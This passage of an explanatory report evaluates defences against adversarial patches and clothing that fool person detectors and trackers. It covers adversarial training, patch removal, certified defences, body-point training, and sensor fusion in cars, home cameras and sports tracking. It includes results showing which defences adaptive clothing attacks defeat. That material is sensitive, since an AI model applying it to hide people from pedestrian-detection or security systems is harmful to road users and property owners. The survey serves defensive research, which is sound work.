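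For sport, FIFA's motion-capture tests can provide accurate player positions, but testers would also need players who deliberately try to confuse the tracker. Each trial should last a whole half, because a swap of two players' identities may last a few seconds or continue until half-time. These trials are slow, so testers might first use recorded matches to find the situations in which swaps last longest, then reproduce those on the pitch.

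## Defences and how far they hold

Engineers can defend a product by training its model to resist attacks, filtering each image, changing the tracker, adding sensors, or choosing what the product does when its evidence is weak. Most published defences target small patches. Wang and colleagues, who designed the tiled camouflage, note that newer attacks use textures that cover the whole body, and that many defences have almost no effect against them.

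### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, software keeps altering the training images to make the detector fail, and the detector learns from the altered versions. In symbols, the engineers look for the weights θ that minimise

E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where x is an image, y its correct boxes, L the detector's error, and the maximum covers every change δ within a set limit. The finished detector runs as fast as before, because only its weights differ.

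The limit on δ matters. Most adversarial training uses faint noise over the whole image, which nobody could produce with a printed pattern. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds visible patches to this noise. During training, each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch, placed at random near the middle of its box so that the detector can't use the patch to locate the box. The patch's side is 28% of the box's diagonal, or about 30 pixels for a person 40 pixels wide and 100 high. Software divides the patch into 64 squares, keeps the 32 where changes affect the error most, and alters their pixels by up to 25% of the brightness range. The noise over the whole image is limited to 1.6% of that range.

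The table shows the average precision of the Faster R-CNN detector at an IoU threshold of 0.5. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are the clothing patterns from 2022 and 2023, applied here to rendered people. All the attacks were adaptive.

| Test | No defence | Noise only | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA photographs, no attack | 96.2% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| INRIA photographs, 2019 patch | 37.3% | 56.1% | 77.6% |
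| Rendered people, no attack | 86.4% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Rendered people, AdvTexture | 0.2% | 30.5% | 60.2% |
| Rendered people, AdvCaT | 0.3% | 39.6% | 56.4% |

Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points on INRIA but rose on the rendered people. Ten defences that did not use adversarial training reached at most 6% against either clothing pattern.

The noise was essential. Training with square patches alone gave 35.4% against the 2019 patch, slightly worse than no defence, and less than 2% against the clothing. Larger training patches did not help either. Li and colleagues guess that a large patch covers too much of the object for the detector to learn from it.

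PBCAT's benefit also depends on the detector. On FCOS, which works in a single pass, it raised average precision against the 2019 patch only from 53.9% to 58.0%. On the query-based DN-DETR, average precision with PBCAT was 56.8% against AdvCaT but 16.8% against AdvTexture. The experiments included no YOLO model, although many of the attacks described earlier target that family. In a harder test on COCO photographs, each object had a separately optimised patch covering 1% to 5% of its bounding box, and average precision for people was only 34.5% even with PBCAT.

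The physical evidence is four videos of people in adversarial clothes. The defended detector detected the people in most frames, but Li and colleagues give no figures. They argue that digital tests are enough because attacks usually weaken in the physical world. That is reasonable for one detector, but defences can rank differently in digital and physical tests, as they did in a study of adversarial clothes published the same year.

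### Finding and removing the pattern

Patch removal cleans the image before detection and leaves the detector unchanged. A program finds areas that resemble a patch, then blanks them, blurs them or fills them in. LGS looks for sharp changes in brightness and weakens them, while Jedi looks for areas where pixel values are unusually hard to predict. SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained on example patches. A related defence, FNC, works inside the detector and caps unusually strong responses.

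These methods are suited to attacks that use a board held in front of the body, because the head and legs remain visible after the program removes the board. If a pattern covers a shirt and trousers, removing all of it removes most of the person. A network trained to find compact patches may also fail to recognise a texture that follows the shape of the body. An attacker with more fabric can spread the effect over a larger area, which probably makes it easier to stay below a cap such as FNC's.

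*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* first tested how patch size affects the FNC defence. When the patch's side was 20% of the diagonal of the person's bounding box, FNC kept average precision above 53%, compared with 37% for an undefended detector. This advantage disappeared when the patch was 1.5 times as wide and high and optimised against FNC.

The study then optimised a texture jointly against three versions of Faster R-CNN: one without a defence, one with noise-based adversarial training and one with FNC. The researchers printed it as a shirt and trousers and tested it against nine defences, seven of which were not used in the optimisation. The table gives some of the results.

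| Defence | Digital average precision | Physical attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 96.1% |
| Noise-based adversarial training | 11.1% | 64.8% |
| LGS | 1.2% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| SAC | 0.6% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | 0.6% | 96.1% |
| FNC | 3.7% | 98.4% |

The attack succeeded in at least 64.8% of frames against each of the nine defences, and in more than 80% when the wearer faced the camera. The rates are all multiples of 1/128, so each probably comes from 128 frames of two actors turning in circles. With this outfit and three others, the attack succeeded exactly as often against SAC and NAPGuard as it did with no defence, which suggests that they found nothing to remove. Jedi ranked first in the digital tests but fifth in the physical ones, so digital tests alone would not have identified the best physical defence.

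The attack succeeded far more often when the attacker knew the defence. Clothes optimised on the undefended detector succeeded in 5.5% of frames against the adversarially trained one, compared with 76.6% for clothes optimised on the adversarially trained detector itself.

PBCAT was not among the nine defences tested against this attack, and its scores might also fall. The same noise-based training method scored 30.5% and 39.6% in the PBCAT experiments but only 6.0% against a texture designed to defeat it. The earlier patterns had to repeat as tiles or resemble camouflage, whereas this attack could change every pixel of the texture freely. Other differences between the tests may explain some of the gap.

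Removing patterns can also hide people from the detector when nobody is attacking. With random textures on the rendered clothes, average precision was 88.5% without a defence and 48.5% with SAC. SAC probably mistook busy clothing for a patch. This would be a serious side effect in a car, since pedestrians in boldly patterned shirts are far more common than attackers.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combine filtering with adversarial training. Their filter compares neighbouring pixels, then the averages of neighbouring blocks of increasing size, and blurs any area with unusually strong contrast at one of these scales. The coarser scales are meant to catch textures made of large blocks of colour. An attacker could lower the contrast to get past the filter, but the detector has learned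 from adversarial training to resist faint changes. Zhang and colleagues report average precision about 22 points higher than with earlier defences, even against attacks designed to defeat their own.

No image filter can stop AdvTraj, the attack by walking, because it leaves the image unaltered.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on a particular image. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) achieves this by blanking parts of the image. It splits the image along each of 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines in turn, and runs the detector once with each side blanked. With one more run on the original image, this makes 121 runs.

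Unless a patch is large enough to cross every line, at least one of the blanked images contains none of it, so the attacker can't influence the boxes found there. The software then merges the boxes from all the runs in a way that prevents an attacker from deleting a good one. To certify a person in a test image, the tester checks every position the patch could take. If, for every position, at least one blanked image without the patch still gives a good enough box, no patch of that size can hide the person.

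In the main tests, Xiang and colleagues assumed one square patch covering 1% of the image. The table shows the share of labelled objects, across all classes, that they could certify with the better of their two detectors on each dataset. They set the detectors to find 80% of objects in VOC, a public set of photographs, and 60% in COCO when there was no attack.

| Where the attacker can put the patch | VOC | COCO |
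|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 68.0% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 55.2% | 28.8% |
| On the object | 22.5% | 15.5% |

Average precision on ordinary images fell by only about one point. But the guarantee is weakest when the patch is on the object, as it is when a person wears a pattern. It also requires only that a box of the right class overlap some part of the object, so a car could still misjudge the distance.

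Most adversarial clothing exceeds the size limit. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, 1% is a square of about 55 pixels. If a person's box is 240 pixels high and 96 wide, a shirt that fills a third of it takes up 2.5% of the image. But when the person is farther away, at 100 pixels high and 40 wide, the permitted square is wider than the person and more than half as tall. A full outfit is a bigger problem, because any blanked half that covers the whole outfit leaves little more than the wearer's head visible. An attacker can also split a pattern into separate patches. In a small test on VOC with two patches of 0.5% each, the certified share for patches on the object was 5.1%.

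Later work on certificates has concentrated on classifiers, which label a whole image instead of finding people in it. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) still uses patches covering about 2% of the image in its standard tests. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the case where a product in use receives an image that already contains a patch. If the software can prove that no patch could change its answer for the received image, then removing the existing patch would not change the answer either. The answer is therefore correct as long as the classifier labels the clean image correctly. According to *MRCert*, existing methods either can't give this proof for patched images or are less accurate on ordinary ones.

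### Teaching a tracker about the body

A patch doesn't have to be on a person to disrupt a single-object tracker. It can hang in the background and attract the tracker's box when the person walks past. Das and colleagues tried to prevent this in SkeleVision by training SiamRPN to locate 17 points on the body, mostly joints, as well as to follow the person. A small additional network receives the features of the template image and predicts the points. Its errors also adjust the main network, which should make the main network rely more on the shape of a body and less on patterns that an attacker can imitate. The total training loss is

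L = L(tracking) + λ · L(body points)

where λ sets the weight of the additional task. The tracker does not need the additional network in use, so the defence should cost no speed.

Das and colleagues used 20 simulated videos from Armory (the ARMORY-CARLA set) and 38 real ones. The attacker had full knowledge of the tracker and optimised one fixed pattern for each video. In the real videos, the digital pattern spanned 64% of the frame, except for a clear area around the person, so it was far larger than an ordinary poster. The table shows mean IoU (%) for λ = 0.2 and the smaller of two attack step sizes.

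| Optimisation steps | Simulated: standard | Simulated: with body points | Real: standard | Real: with body points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 69.5 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 68.6 |
| 10 | 48.3 | 51.9 | 54.3 | 57.3 |
| 50 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 48.5 | 52.8 |
| 100 | 26.6 | 28.2 | 44.9 | 52.5 |
| 200 | 24.7 | 25.2 | 45.4 | 47.7 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 21.1 | – | – |

The additional training helped in all 24 attack settings, by an average of about 2 points on the simulated videos and 4 on the real ones. These gains are small compared with the damage from the attacks, which after 1,000 steps had removed more than two-thirds of each tracker's overlap on the simulated videos. The additional steps require only computing time, a minor obstacle for someone who prepares a poster in advance, although Das and colleagues present them as a burden on the attacker.

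The researchers also chose λ by comparing five weights on the same test videos, which makes the result look better than it is. With λ = 1, the tracker did better than the standard one on the simulated videos for up to 100 steps at this step size, but worse from 200 steps onwards.

Later defences for single-object trackers have mostly addressed faint digital changes to the video. *LRR* (2024) rebuilds each frame using earlier frames and a language model's description of the target, and it improved tracking under four such attacks. *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) puts a small network in front of the tracker. The network takes up to 5 milliseconds per frame, and Wu, Yu and colleagues report that it remains effective against attacks designed to defeat it. Neither result shows how well these defences would work against a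 printed poster behind the person.

Simple filters give mixed results for multi-object trackers, and a filter that works on one tracker may do little for a closely related one. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, flooding MOTR with false queries lowered its HOTA score on MOT17 from 58.6 to 45.9, and three filters, one of which adds random noise, raised it only to about 47. For MOTRv2, the attack lowered the score from 60.0 to 39.3, and the filters raised it to about 53.

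### Do other sensors solve the problem?

An event camera records brightness changes at each pixel within microseconds instead of capturing frames, which makes it attractive for cars. It also ignores colour, so most adversarial prints would lose part of their pattern. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, got around this with clothing made of black and white blocks, whose edges cause strong changes in brightness as the wearer moves. They simulated a walking person, converted the video to event data and optimised the blocks to lower the detector's confidence. For the physical test, they printed the pattern on paper and made it into clothes.

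The table shows the share of short event sequences in which the detector missed the person. Indoors, the comparison was with two ordinary outfits.

| Detector's threshold | Simulation | Indoors | Outdoors | Ordinary clothes indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0% and 0% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 37.9% | 21.6% | 0% and 0% |
| 0.25 | 63.1% | 74.3% | 46.0% | 4.3% and 0% |

Average precision indoors was 0.0% at every threshold, even though a low threshold seemed to defeat the attack. The boxes that counted as detections at 0.01 must therefore have been badly placed or ranked below false alarms. The detector was also unreliable on the ordinary outfits, where its average precision never exceeded 20%. In simulation, a pattern on the legs alone hid the person in 21.9% of sequences, compared with 4.7% for the upper body, presumably because legs move more.

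Infrared cameras can also be fooled, even when combined with ordinary cameras, as the clothing tests described earlier showed. Lin and colleagues cite attacks on thermal detectors from 2021 to 2023, including one that used small light bulbs, and a 2023 attack on the near-infrared detectors that surveillance cameras use at night.

Printed patterns should not affect radar or lidar, but how much these sensors help depends on how the product combines them with the camera. Suppose a pattern makes the camera miss a pedestrian in 80% of encounters, and an unaffected radar independently misses 10%. A car that brakes when either sensor detects the pedestrian would miss 8%, while a car that brakes only when both do would miss 82%, slightly more than with the camera alone.

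However, manufacturers have a good reason to require sensors to agree before the car brakes. If each of two sensors independently reports a person in 1% of situations where nobody is there, a car that brakes on either report will brake falsely in about 2% of them, and one that requires both will do so in 0.01%. Such a rule might explain why two cars in the IIHS test hit the dummy in reflective strips although they probably had radar, but IIHS did not examine their software. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, the independent sensor that prevented every accident could trigger the brakes by itself.

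### What each product can do when it is unsure

A car has to decide within a few frames, so defences that add no computation at run time, such as adversarial training, suit it best. Xiang and colleagues used several graphics processors and other optimisations to run their certified defence in 40 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 0.44 m. The delay would be tolerable, but the hardware would be expensive for a guarantee that does not cover most clothing.

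A car can also slow down gently when its sensors disagree. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 40 km/h needs 11 m to stop. If it slows at 2 m/s², which is below the limit in the US false-activation tests, it reaches 30 km/h after 13.5 m and then needs less than 7 m to stop. If it starts slowing when the person is 30 m away, an attack has to last about 2.5 seconds instead of 1.7 and keep working at closer range, where the adversarial T-shirts in the driving simulation mostly failed. However, anyone who can make the sensors disagree can slow traffic, although this is less dangerous than emergency braking.

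A home camera has more time but much less computing power. If its processor takes 0.1 seconds to run the detector once, the certified defence's 121 runs would take about 12 seconds, but the sample requirement allows only ten. A magnetic contact on the door costs little and is unaffected by clothing. Suppose an intruder's outfit hides them from the camera on 40% of visits and the contact independently fails 2% of the time. Only 0.8% of entries through that door would then go undetected by both devices. However, the contact gives no warning until the door opens, and it doesn't help if the intruder uses a window or jams both devices' wireless connection.

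The camera could also send an alert when it detects prolonged movement but no person. That would catch some intruders in adversarial clothing, but trees and cats would trigger it too, and owners might mute all alerts as a result. To reduce false alarms, the camera could save the footage each time but alert the owner only if the door sensor also detects an opening.

Sports systems can often delay deciding which player is which. When two pairings score almost equally, as in the AdvTraj example, a tracker could keep both and choose once a shirt number becomes visible. If the data is for coaching, the tracker can wait until the end of the match. A live betting feed can't wait that long, but a bookmaker could suspend bets on a player whose identity is uncertain.
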